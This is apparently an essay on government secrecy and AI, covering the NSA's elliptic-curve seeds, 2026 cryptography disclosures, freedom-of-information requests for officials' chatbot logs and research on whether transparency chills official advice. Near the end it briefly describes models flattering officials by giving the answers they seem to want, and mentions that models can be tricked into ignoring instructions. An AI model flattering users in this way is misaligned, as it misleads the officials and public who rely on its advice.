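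The answer also limits what the NSA could have done. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how an agency might have steered a curve into a hypothetical weak class if it could choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and each second gives one starting value for the generator. Valsorda generously allows the agency any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each start, which makes about a billion (2³⁰) possibilities, a trillion times too few. He still cannot explain why roughly half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard.

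The damage was modest, since Valsorda says serious practitioners had not been worried even before the discovery. But the case shows that later disclosure works only if someone kept a record. By the time people asked, the NSA's own employee misremembered what he had done, so even a fully candid agency would have given the public a false answer. An AI system that makes a technical choice on a classified network can record its reasons at the time with almost no effort. That record will help only if the agency keeps it, and the government contracts Forethought describes often forbid the AI company to keep a copy.

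### The December warnings

Two months later, the NSA again asked the public to trust it about cryptography. On December 2, 2026, the agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In its own notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws* (2026). The NSA did not say what the discoveries were or which systems they affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

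Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

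This was partial disclosure of the kind Thompson describes, and some of it was well designed. People can follow the advice to switch to the new standards without knowing how an attack works. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several older methods. There is good reason to hide the attack itself, because replacing encryption takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses first, do not expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027.

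Hiding which cryptography is weak is harder to defend. A hospital with a small technical staff cannot replace everything at once and needs to know where to start. Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent security researcher, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and would rather hear from NIST than from the NSA. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply after the announcement.

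The silence did not last long either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography and that Anthropic found it in October. If so, ruling out a backdoor in the NSA's seeds did not make the curves safe. Also in October, Anthropic published its account of the seeds and told readers that there was "no action to be taken", which was fair as a comment on the seeds. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic already knew of the other problem when it wrote this, because the companies are withholding the dates, among other details. Partial disclosure can hide facts that would embarrass the people disclosing, as well as facts that would help attackers.

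The rules behind the secrecy were also secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the AI companies had discussed the problem privately since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause this research. The NSA also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the handling of the encryption problem was smart.

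The NSA has proposed that people in the AI industry hold security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and that it get a first look at any significant findings, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research once the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail, because foreign companies would continue the research and nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

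Altman may be right that elected governments should make this decision, but that is a reason to make the rules in public. Citizens learned of these proposals from anonymous sources. There was an excuse for secrecy in the summer, because rival governments could have learned where to look from a sudden new rule about cryptographic research, but that excuse no longer applied after December 2. Publishing a rule that companies must report serious weaknesses to the NSA would not reveal any weakness, but it would let people ask whether a codebreaking agency should be the first to hear about a broken code, and how long it could use the flaw before anybody repaired it.

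### Logs on classified networks

The government knows much more about the companies' models than the companies know about how the government uses them. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in June 2025, it said that only people working in classified environments could use them, and that the models refused less often when handling classified material. In a court filing in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public sector business, said that Anthropic could not see the prompts or other data that military users entered into Claude, and that it could update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

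OpenAI described a closer relationship when it announced its own agreement on classified work in February 2026. It said it would supply the model only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep employees with security clearances involved. Those employees may notice misuse that Anthropic would miss. However, their clearances bind them to secrecy, so they can warn their superiors and the customer but not the public. Neither company describes giving an independent auditor regular access to what officials have asked for.

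Agencies keep records of what people do on classified networks. After WikiLeaks published US military and diplomatic files, President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to set up programs against insider threats, and the standards that followed require them to monitor their users. So the most frequent readers of these logs are security staff looking for an employee who might leak. A log of requests to an AI system would also show whether a senior official had asked it to bury a finding, but checking for that is not the security staff's job.

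Government overseers can ask for the logs, within limits. The Defense Department's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records, but the defense secretary can stop an audit that would require access to operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress learns of it. The Government Accountability Office can sue most agencies for records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Congressional intelligence committees can also demand information, but they need to know what to ask for.

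An AI system could make these inspections much more effective. An inspector with a few assistants cannot read a million conversations, but a second model could search them for requests to hide, delete or reword something, and show the inspector the passages. It could also count how many documents each office had classified, for what stated reason and for how long, and publish the totals without the documents. This works only if the officials under inspection cannot edit the logs or choose which ones the inspector sees.

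### When cleared overseers can stand in for the public

Inspectors, judges and legislators with clearances can assess officials on citizens' behalf, so a government AI system can often give these overseers the facts about a secret program instead of publishing them. If an agency overspends on a secret satellite, a committee can cut the agency's budget without telling voters what the satellite photographs.

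But overseers can judge well only if they are well informed. In October 2011 John Bates, who presided over the secret court that supervises US intelligence surveillance, complained that the government had admitted three times in under three years to seriously misdescribing a large collection program. The judges had approved something different from what the NSA was doing. They heard only the government's side and depended on the agency to explain its own technology. A system that could answer a judge's questions directly from the agency's records would have helped them a good deal.

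Even well-informed overseers cannot consent to a secret rule on behalf of people who don't know it exists, though they can check whether officials obey it. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls, under a reading of the Patriot Act that was itself secret. Members of the intelligence committees knew about the program. In 2011 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, warned colleagues that Americans would be "stunned" and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out through a leak in 2013. After public debate, Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, though cleared overseers had accepted it for years.

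Overseers also cannot protect people who need to protect themselves. A senator who knows about a weak cipher cannot update a hospital's computers, and an inspector who knows about contaminated water cannot stop a town from drinking it. Suppose the contamination came from a weapons plant at a secret location. The ministry's AI system would have no good reason to tell residents about the plant, but it could tell them what was in the water, how dangerous it was and when to expect the next test. It should give the rest to the plant's inspectors and the legislature's defense committee, who can find out why the plant was leaking and who approved it. Even if naming the chemical would reveal what the plant makes, residents still need to know not to drink the water.

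## What public records laws show of officials' use of AI

Most government files are not classified, and in many countries anyone may ask to see them without giving a reason. Freedom of information laws reverse Armstrong's rule by requiring an agency to have a legal reason to withhold a document. When officials use a chatbot at work, the documents can include their prompts (the questions and instructions they type) and the model's answers. Since 2025, reporters have used these laws to find out what officials ask AI to do.

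### A request to a US agency

A requester can get a federal official's prompts only if someone kept them. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their policies and decisions. It covers information that an agency made or received in the course of public business, but only if the agency preserves it, or should, as evidence of its activities or for the facts it contains. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal records, advised agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using AI does not by itself create a record. A prompt is probably a record if an official saves it in an agency system and then circulates it or uses it for official purposes, but probably not if the official keeps it only for personal convenience. A conversation stored only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers may never become a record,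 because the agency has not necessarily "received" it.

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, but it doesn't help people obtain an official's conversation with an AI system if the agency no longer has it. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the act requires agencies to release documents they have, but not to create or keep documents. The case concerned notes of Henry Kissinger's phone calls, which he had moved from the State Department to the Library of Congress.

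A surviving conversation must also be an "agency record", a separate test from the one in the Federal Records Act. The agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that daily agendas that an official's staff had circulated were agency records, but appointment calendars that officials kept for their own use were not. A prompt that a press officer used to write a public statement seems closer to the agendas. It is less clear who controls a conversation in a free account that the official opened himself.

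The agency must then release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Officials may not classify a document to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but judges seldom overturn their classification decisions. Exemption 5 covers, among other things, deliberative material, meaning advice and drafts that come before a decision. Agencies generally have to release the facts in it, and since 2016 they have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes that the Department of Housing and Urban Development cited Exemption 5 when it refused to release AI prompts and answers it had used in writing policy (*Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws*, Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026).

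An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response, but only if the record's existence is itself exempt information. An intelligence agency could plausibly refuse to say whether its analysts had asked a model about a particular foreign general, but a water agency would struggle to justify the same reply about a test of tap water.

### A request to a British department

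In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to learn whether a public authority holds information and, if so, to receive it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is clearer about AI than the US National Archives is. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* states that the act covers both the information staff generate with AI for work and the prompts they used, if the authority holds them. The authority must search an AI tool's saved conversations if a request covers them. It can't withhold a model's answer for being wrong, but it should tell the requester any doubts it has about the accuracy.

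Some exemptions are absolute. For example, the department can withhold a document under the act if it came from the intelligence services or concerns them, however much the public would gain from reading it. Most exemptions are qualified, including those for national security in general, the making of government policy and the free and frank exchange of views. These require a public interest test, under which the department may withhold information only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must disclose. The department can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds something, but under a qualified exemption it must justify that refusal by the same test. A requester who disagrees can complain to the regulator and then appeal to a tribunal.

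American law, unlike British law, has no general test that weighs the public interest in disclosure. Once a court accepts that a document is properly classified, its importance to voters doesn't affect whether it must be released. A British requester therefore has a better chance, in theory, of seeing a minister's embarrassing prompt. But a British department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, and a badly organized archive makes that limit easy to exceed.

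### The technology secretary's questions

The best-known British case concerned Peter Kyle, who as technology secretary had said publicly that he used ChatGPT. In January 2025 somebody asked his department for an export of his entire ChatGPT history. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records the outcome as "information withheld". According to London Freelance's *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*, *New Scientist* reporter Chris Stokel-Walker was refused at first but had more success when he asked only for queries that Kyle had entered "in an official capacity".

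The released queries were mild. The Independent reported that Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, and which podcasts would give him a wide audience. The logs allowed London Freelance to raise the fair question of whether a minister should declare a conflict of interest when he asks ChatGPT how to get more people to use products like it.

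The release mattered more as a precedent. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that requests for officials' search histories had failed on the ground that a search produces no new information. A chatbot writes something new each time, so conversations with it look more like an exchange of emails.

Later requests ran into missing records. Thousands of civil servants used Redbox, the British government's in-house chatbot, but departments told *New Scientist* that they had not kept the prompts. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that Jon Baines, a data protection specialist, found this surprising. When somebody asked for the ChatGPT accounts of Scottish ministers, officials found no logged visits to the site from government devices, so they had nothing to release. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* adds that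 access logs go back only six months. The logs would not show a minister's use of ChatGPT on her own phone.

### The Washington logs

Nate Sanford, a reporter in Washington State, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. He reports in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) that most of the conversations were mundane, with staff fixing spreadsheets or softening the tone of an email. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully. Both redacted little, and the redactions Sanford describes covered things like details of an active police investigation and computer code for tracking homeless encampments.

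The logs showed that officials in both cities had used ChatGPT to write correspondence. A Bellingham official pasted in an email from an elderly man who couldn't afford his utilities and asked ChatGPT for "a sympathetic response", which began by thanking him and saying "I hear your frustration." Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a letter, written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt, urging him to support a bill on police drones. Everett had told its staff in 2024 to label AI material that it released for public policy decisions, but none of the records that Sanford reviewed carried a label. In another letter, Bellingham's mayor supported a Native American nation's grant application, and about half of the sentences matched ChatGPT's output fully or in part. Zansberg later overstated the match by describing that half as a verbatim copy.

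In one of the more serious cases in the logs, an employee gave ChatGPT the campaign website of a boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for the candidate. Further reporting on the disclosures showed that a Bellingham employee had used AI in awarding a city contract. The National Association of Attorneys General (2026) cited the Bellingham case when it urged state lawyers to prepare for more such records requests.

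Sanford received no chat histories from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job, but she told him that nothing was saved because she had not been logged in. She considered the work "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. She may well be right that the chats were transitory, but nobody else can check, and a mayor with something to hide could rely on the same rule about transitory records.

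### The Kingsland logs

The fullest release of officials' chatbot sessions so far came from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In the fall of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used to help write laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, handed over all 1,974 sessions in his free ChatGPT account. Hsieh describes them in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

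In December 2025 Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, asked ChatGPT to rewrite another county's proposed data center rules for his city. It produced a draft in under a minute. The city council passed the ordinance 3-0 less than three months later, and one member praised whoever had put it together. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the text referred to a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognize one of the ordinance's water fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

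Residents began demanding answers after a landowner sought to rezone about 700 acres for a technology park. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had not held the public hearing that state law required for the zoning change. As he drafted replies to residents, he told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law."

That prompt is better evidence than anything in the emails themselves, because a resident who read the reworded reply could not have known what its author was worried about. Before chatbots, an official with the same worry might have kept it private or mentioned it only to a colleague. Officials who use chatbots have to spell out what they want a text to achieve, which creates a record of intent that earlier governments rarely left. Britain's Hillsborough Law would make that record more valuable, as evidence for its offence of misleading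 the public.

The logs can't show how common any of this is, because they come from officials who kept their conversations and governments that agreed to release them. Spell was more forthcoming than almost everyone else Hsieh asked.

### The dispute over prompts

In September 2026 American lawyers argued over how much of this material the law protects from deletion. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warned that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. Writing at Reason a day later, the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed readers to an article by Zansberg, who argues more broadly that prompts and answers should generally count as public records whenever officials use them for public business. Zansberg concedes that no court has yet published a decision on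 this, and he expects poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege to decide many disputes.

State law often supports treating officials' exchanges with AI as public records. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, a North Carolina official "makes" a prompt and "receives" an answer, so both are public records if they concern the official's duties. The National Archives applies the same two verbs but counts less material as records, partly because the federal definition also requires that the material be worth preserving.

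The National Archives has practical reasons for caution. Agencies would have to store an enormous number of trivial conversations, and some would be private. One city employee in Sanford's logs wanted a polite way to decline a birthday party. Zansberg goes too far when he says the public is entitled to know the data and algorithms behind a chatbot's answers. A city that subscribes to ChatGPT does not have OpenAI's training data, so it could not release it.

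But the federal guidance protects the most useful evidence least. Even when a prompt is a record, an agency may treat it as "intermediary", meaning that staff used it to create another document, and destroy it once that document exists. A federal official who typed Spell's instruction could therefore keep the polished email and delete the prompt. Agencies can also destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, once they no longer need them. Some states are moving in the same direction. In January 2026, the Georgia AI Advisory Council (2026) listed treating chatbot logs as "transitory by default" among the trends in the field.

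A better rule would require an agency to keep an AI conversation for as long as it keeps the law, public statement or benefits decision that the conversation helped produce. The agency could immediately delete a conversation about a birthday party. The agency should also release conversations whole, because an answer makes little sense without the question. A federal court has treated a text-message conversation as a single record for a similar reason, according to the DC Office of Open Government (2026).

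### Access to records but not to answers

These laws let people obtain documents but don't oblige an agency to answer questions, so even a perfect archive would leave a gap in what people can learn. Georgia has an explicit rule that no agency must prepare a report, summary or compilation that does not already exist, according to the City of Pooler's *Open Records Requests* (2013). In most places, "Is my water safe?" is not a valid request. A resident must ask for test results, guess roughly when they were written, and interpret them herself.

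Legislators sensibly set this limit because answering a question used to take a civil servant a day in the files, and a few persistent people could have occupied a whole department. An AI system that has already read the files can answer in seconds at almost no cost. Such a system can also read a growing share of records, since US agencies must manage and preserve in electronic form all records created since June 2024 (Baron and Wilczek, 2026).

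Courts have already loosened the limit for databases. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that an agency does not create a new record when it runs a query to pull a total from data it holds. British authorities must likewise supply a figure if they can compile it from their records without much skill or judgment. But answering a question such as "When did the ministry first know?" takes judgment, because someone must decide which documents show knowledge. Voters most need answers to questions like this, which a minister with the same system can ask at any time.

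### Should the public be able to question the system?

If citizens are the principals, there is a strong case for such a right. If people are entitled to the facts that show how officials used their power, it should not matter whether someone had already compiled those facts in one document. The objections are that a system might also reveal other information and that its answers might be false.

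Privacy is the most difficult problem, since answers that are harmless separately can reveal private information together. Suppose the water ministry's system withholds the names of people who complained but gives totals. A man asks how many households in the town have complained, and the answer is 41. He then asks for the total without the house next door, and the answer is 40, so he knows that his neighbor complained. Statistical offices guard against this by rounding totals or adding small random errors, but a chatbot that accepts any question in any wording gives people many more ways to try to work out what was withheld.

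The system would also pose a security problem, because anyone could question it, including a foreign intelligence service asking a million questions. Even a refusal can reveal a secret. If the system replies that the ministry holds nothing on nine chemicals but declines to comment on a tenth, it reveals that the ministry holds something on the tenth. To prevent this, it would have to refuse every question in a sensitive category, as an agency does when it will neither confirm nor deny that records exist, and someone outside the ministry would have to make sure the category stayed small. People can also trick models into ignoring their instructions, so it is safest to keep secret files where the public's system cannot open them.

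An AI system's answers can also be inaccurate. When an Everett employee asked ChatGPT to summarize 29 public comments on the city's plan, its summary described significant concern about rapid development. The employee had read the comments and found them mostly in favor of more housing. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a citizen who can't see the files can't catch the ones that remain. The ministry could also instruct the system to give vague or soothing answers.

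These risks are a much weaker objection to a right to a reviewed answer than to letting the public query all of a ministry's files directly. The system would answer at once from documents that the ministry had already published or cleared, and cite them. For anything else, it would find the relevant files and draft an answer, and an official would check the draft for exempt material before sending it with the supporting documents. A requester who doubted the answer could complain to the regulator, which could use the same question to search the full files. The ICO already suggests that authorities use AI to search their records, summarize complicated documents and improve redaction, provided that staff are confident they are not withholding anything improperly. A duty to answer would be a small extension of that advice.

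Such a right would bring more questions, some of them frivolous. The ICO thinks many authorities may have received more requests in 2025 because people used AI to write them, and staff complain that these requests are long, repetitive and hard to interpret. But some are long because people are trying to describe documents they have never seen, and a plain question is easier to write and to answer.

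### The water case

Suppose a journalist hears about the complaints and asks the ministry for its test results for the town, the prompts used to write its public statements on the water, and the names of the people who complained.

The ministry should release the laboratory finding. In Britain, the finding would probably fall under separate regulations on environmental information, which presume disclosure and apply a public interest test to almost every exception. In the United States, a laboratory result is a fact, so the exemption for deliberation should not protect it. Delay is the problem, because both countries normally allow 20 working days for a response and US agencies often take far longer. The journalist could ask a US agency for faster treatment on the ground that delay threatens someone's life or safety, but he would need to know about the danger first.

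The prompts are less certain to be disclosed. The press officer's instruction to leave out the finding helped to produce an official statement, so it should count as a record in both countries. Under the federal guidance, though, a US agency might delete it as soon as the statement was finished. If the agency kept it, it could call the instruction part of a draft and cite Exemption 5 to withhold it. In Britain, the exemption for frank discussion depends on the reasonable opinion of a "qualified person", who in a government department is a minister. This may be the same minister the prompt embarrasses, although the regulator can overrule the minister on where the public interest lies.

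The request for a denial is the most revealing, and it is also the one a US agency could most easily lose. If the system refused to write the denial, the agency had nothing to act on, and the National Archives says AI results that an agency never acts on are probably not records. A ministry that wanted to learn from such incidents, or to prove that its safeguards work, would keep a record of every refusal.

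The ministry should withhold the complainants' names, because both countries protect personal information and the journalist doesn't need them. It can give him the number of complaints by month and district, in areas large enough to hide any one household.

With a right to a reviewed answer, the journalist could have asked whether any recent test had found contamination in the town's water. The system would have found the laboratory report in seconds, and an official would have needed a few minutes to confirm that no exemption covered it. If the official had refused to send the answer, the journalist could have taken the dated refusal to the regulator that afternoon.

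## Does openness make official advice worse?

The US exemption for deliberation and the British one for frank discussion both rest on the argument that advisers speak frankly only in private, so ministers will get worse advice if the public can read it. The US Supreme Court made this argument in 1974, when it ruled on President Nixon's claim to keep his conversations secret. People who expect the public to read their remarks, the court said, "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances" (quoted in Prat 2005, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*). Heseltine said much the same about civil servants after the Ponting trial, in support of leaving disclosure to ministers. If the argument is right, citizens have a reason to let officials keep some advice from them even when no enemy would gain by reading it.

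### Why an adviser might suppress a good idea

Prat, an economist, asks when people are better off not seeing what their agents do. The agents in his model want others to think them able, perhaps because their next job depends on it, but they are not lazy or corrupt. Suppose an adviser finds evidence for an unusual conclusion. If able people mostly reach the usual conclusion, the unusual one will make him look less able, so he may drop it. The decision is then worse, and because able and less able advisers now give the same advice, nobody can tell them apart.

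An example shows how large the effect can be. A government must choose between policies A and B. A is right 70 percent of the time, and B is right otherwise. Half the advisers are strong and always know which policy is right. The other half are weak and judge correctly 80 percent of the time, whichever policy is right. Advisers know which kind they are. The public sees the advice but never learns which policy was right. Weak advisers care almost entirely about looking strong and only slightly about being right.

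1. Strong advisers recommend B 30 percent of the time, exactly as often as B is right.
2. An honest weak adviser would recommend B more often. He would correctly favor it in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent of cases and mistakenly favor it in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent, which makes 38 percent.
3. Recommending B would therefore look bad. Of the advisers who recommended B, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44 percent would be strong. Of those who recommended A, 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53 percent would be.
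4. So a weak adviser whose analysis favors B is tempted to recommend A. As more weak advisers do this, B becomes a less damaging thing to recommend. The temptation all but disappears when they recommend B 30 percent of the time, because then half of the advisers behind either recommendation are strong.
5. To get from 38 percent to 30, weak advisers must suppress 8 of every 38 analyses that favor B, or about 21 percent.
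6. When a weak adviser's analysis favors B, B is right in 24 cases out of 38, or 63 percent. By recommending A instead, he cuts his chance of being right from 63 percent to 37. He does this in 8 percent of all cases, which costs him about 2 percentage points overall, so he is right about 78 percent of the time and not 80.

Openness makes the advice only two points worse overall, but the errors come where they do the most harm. When A is the wrong policy, an honest weak adviser would warn against it 80 percent of the time, while one protecting his reputation does so only 63 percent of the time. The public also learns nothing about which advisers are strong, because the chance that an adviser is strong stays at one half after either recommendation.

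His slight preference for being right matters too. Without it, a weak adviser could ignore his analysis and recommend B at random 30 percent of the time. He would look just as strong but be right in only 58 percent of cases.

### When the public also learns who was right

Keeping the advice private would solve the problem in this example, because the weak adviser would have no audience to impress. Publishing the outcomes along with the advice would also solve it. Strong advisers are never wrong, so a single mistake would expose an adviser as weak, while a correct recommendation would raise the public's estimate that he is strong to 1 / (1 + 0.8) = 56 percent. A weak adviser whose analysis favors B has a 63 percent chance of earning that estimate if he recommends B and 37 percent if he recommends A. He therefore gives his honest view, recommending B 38 percent of the time and being right 80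 percent of the time. Honesty is still his better choice if the public learns only roughly four in ten outcomes.

Outcomes do not always help this much. In Prat's own example, roughly restated with a reservoir in place of his abstract states, the reservoir is equally likely to be leaking or sound. A good engineer always recognizes a leak but can only guess when there is none, and a bad engineer always guesses. Only a bad engineer can miss a real leak, but good and bad engineers are equally likely to raise a false alarm. If the public sees the reports and later learns the truth, every engineer therefore reports a leak whatever the instruments show, and is right half the time. If the public learns only whether the engineer was right, without seeing the report, engineers follow their instruments and are right 62.5 percent of the time.

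Prat shows that publishing advice as well as results is harmful when one recommendation is much better evidence of ability than the other. Otherwise it helps, because the public can judge advisers better. Unlike the advisers in the first example, his do not know their own ability, but he reports that his main results also hold when advisers know it. He also concludes that governments should not reveal advice before its consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out.

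### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. He warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts after five years and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that outsiders would read it.

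Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often once they knew about the transcripts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from the same data, leaving out 1993. Voting members voiced disagreement in 48 of 325 recorded opinions (15 percent) in the four years before they knew about the transcripts and 27 of 320 (8 percent) in the four years after. Among the Fed's governors, who work together in Washington, disagreements fell from 17 to 5. Setting monetary policy had not obviously become easier, since the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the second period.

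Swank and colleagues suspect that the real argument moved to informal meetings beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that the governors' discussion the day before a committee meeting was "a much truer give-and-take" than the meeting itself. But Meyer arrived after the change, so he could not know whether publication had caused this.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 and used software to measure what each member talked about. In discussions of policy, the average member asked 29 percent fewer questions after the change. Some of that fall may be due to light editing of the later transcripts, which could have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared members within the same meetings, on the theory that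 newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers cut their questions by a further 52 percent of the earlier average. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan.

But newcomers also came better prepared. In the earlier part of each meeting, when members gave their prepared views of the economy, newcomers used many more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. Their topics also better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, would talk about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues infer that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. This is plausible, though colleagues can take up a bad idea as readily as a good one. The evidence of conformity is also less firm than it looks. Hansen and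 colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members discussed. When they instead used the dissent Meade coded by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to measure whether the advice got better or worse, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After the change, members again disagreed with the chair less often, but they were an estimated to be more likely overall to recommend the right policy. They did better in recessions and worse in booms. Many members had a standing preference for high or low interest rates and hid it when they wanted to look like experts, so on this account some of the lost dissent was only bias.

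That finding deserves some caution, because nobody can look up which interest rate was right in 1974. Iaryczower and colleagues infer the right rate with a model in which true experts always know the answer, as the strong advisers do in the example above. If real experts often disagree for good reasons, the model will undervalue dissent. The Fed also waits five years to publish, by which time everybody can see how the economy turned out. Its experience therefore supports openness after the event, but is little evidence on whether to publish advice the next morning.

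### Freedom of information in Britain

Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005, and Tony Blair, whose government passed it, later called it one of his greatest regrets. Researchers at University College London studied its effects on central government, local government and Parliament. Worthy and Hazell write in *Disruptive or beneficial?* that they "looked hard for evidence of a 'chilling effect', but could find none". Government records had become worse, but Worthy and Hazell blamed email and mobile phones. Requests to central government rose from 30,000 in 2005 to 46,000 in 2014, so officials had many opportunities to notice the law.

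Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, adds that officials expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. Departments also had not begun to rely more on the two exemptions that protect decision-making. He is less reassuring about senior politicians. An inquiry in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate requests. During the Covid pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told a chat group that he was deleting its messages because a request could cover them.

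The British research has two weaknesses as a test of the chilling argument. An official who has stopped writing things down has little reason to tell a researcher, and advice that nobody gave leaves no evidence. More importantly, the act lets departments withhold much of their frank advice, so the studies show that officials can work under a law with this exemption, but not how they would behave without it.

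### A model has no career

The usual argument for confidential advice gives little reason to hide the advice a language model gives a minister. The argument is that officials whose advice is published will favour what sounds sensible, to protect their reputations and careers. A model has no career to protect, and the public can judge its ability by other means, because a ministry can test it on past questions with known answers and publish the score.

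Models can still conform for other reasons. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. A model may therefore give a minister the answer he seems to want. Secrecy would not prevent this, and outsiders who read the exchange might notice the flattery. The company behind the model also has a reputation to protect and a contract to renew, so if an unpopular recommendation drew ridicule, it might train the next version to give blander advice. Every ministry using that version would then lose the same warnings at once. Publishing how the advice turned out would help, as it does with human advisers.

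A ministry can also measure the effect directly, which is very hard to do with people. It can ask a model the same question many times, tell it in half the trials that the answer will be public, and compare the answers.

The official who types the question does have a career, and his prompts may show what he doesn't understand, which of his own policies he doubts, and which unpopular options he has considered. Peter Kyle's question about the meaning of "quantum" was sensible, but the next minister may prefer not to ask it. The closest evidence comes from the Fed's transcripts. Members asked fewer questions once they knew they had an audience, and the drop was largest among newcomers, who presumably had the most to learn. An official can also move his questions to a private account on his own phone, much as politicians moved their conversations to WhatsApp. The public would then have no record,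 and the ministry's secrets would be on servers it doesn't control.

### Different rules for answers and prompts

A ministry could publish a model's advice on a major decision as soon as it announces the decision, unless the advice contains something secret for another reason. It could withhold the official's exploratory questions until the results of the decision are visible, but let auditors read the questions at any time. The delay needs a fixed limit, because some results take decades to appear. Five years may suit a central bank, but it is too long for ministers, who would usually have faced an election before the public could read their questions.

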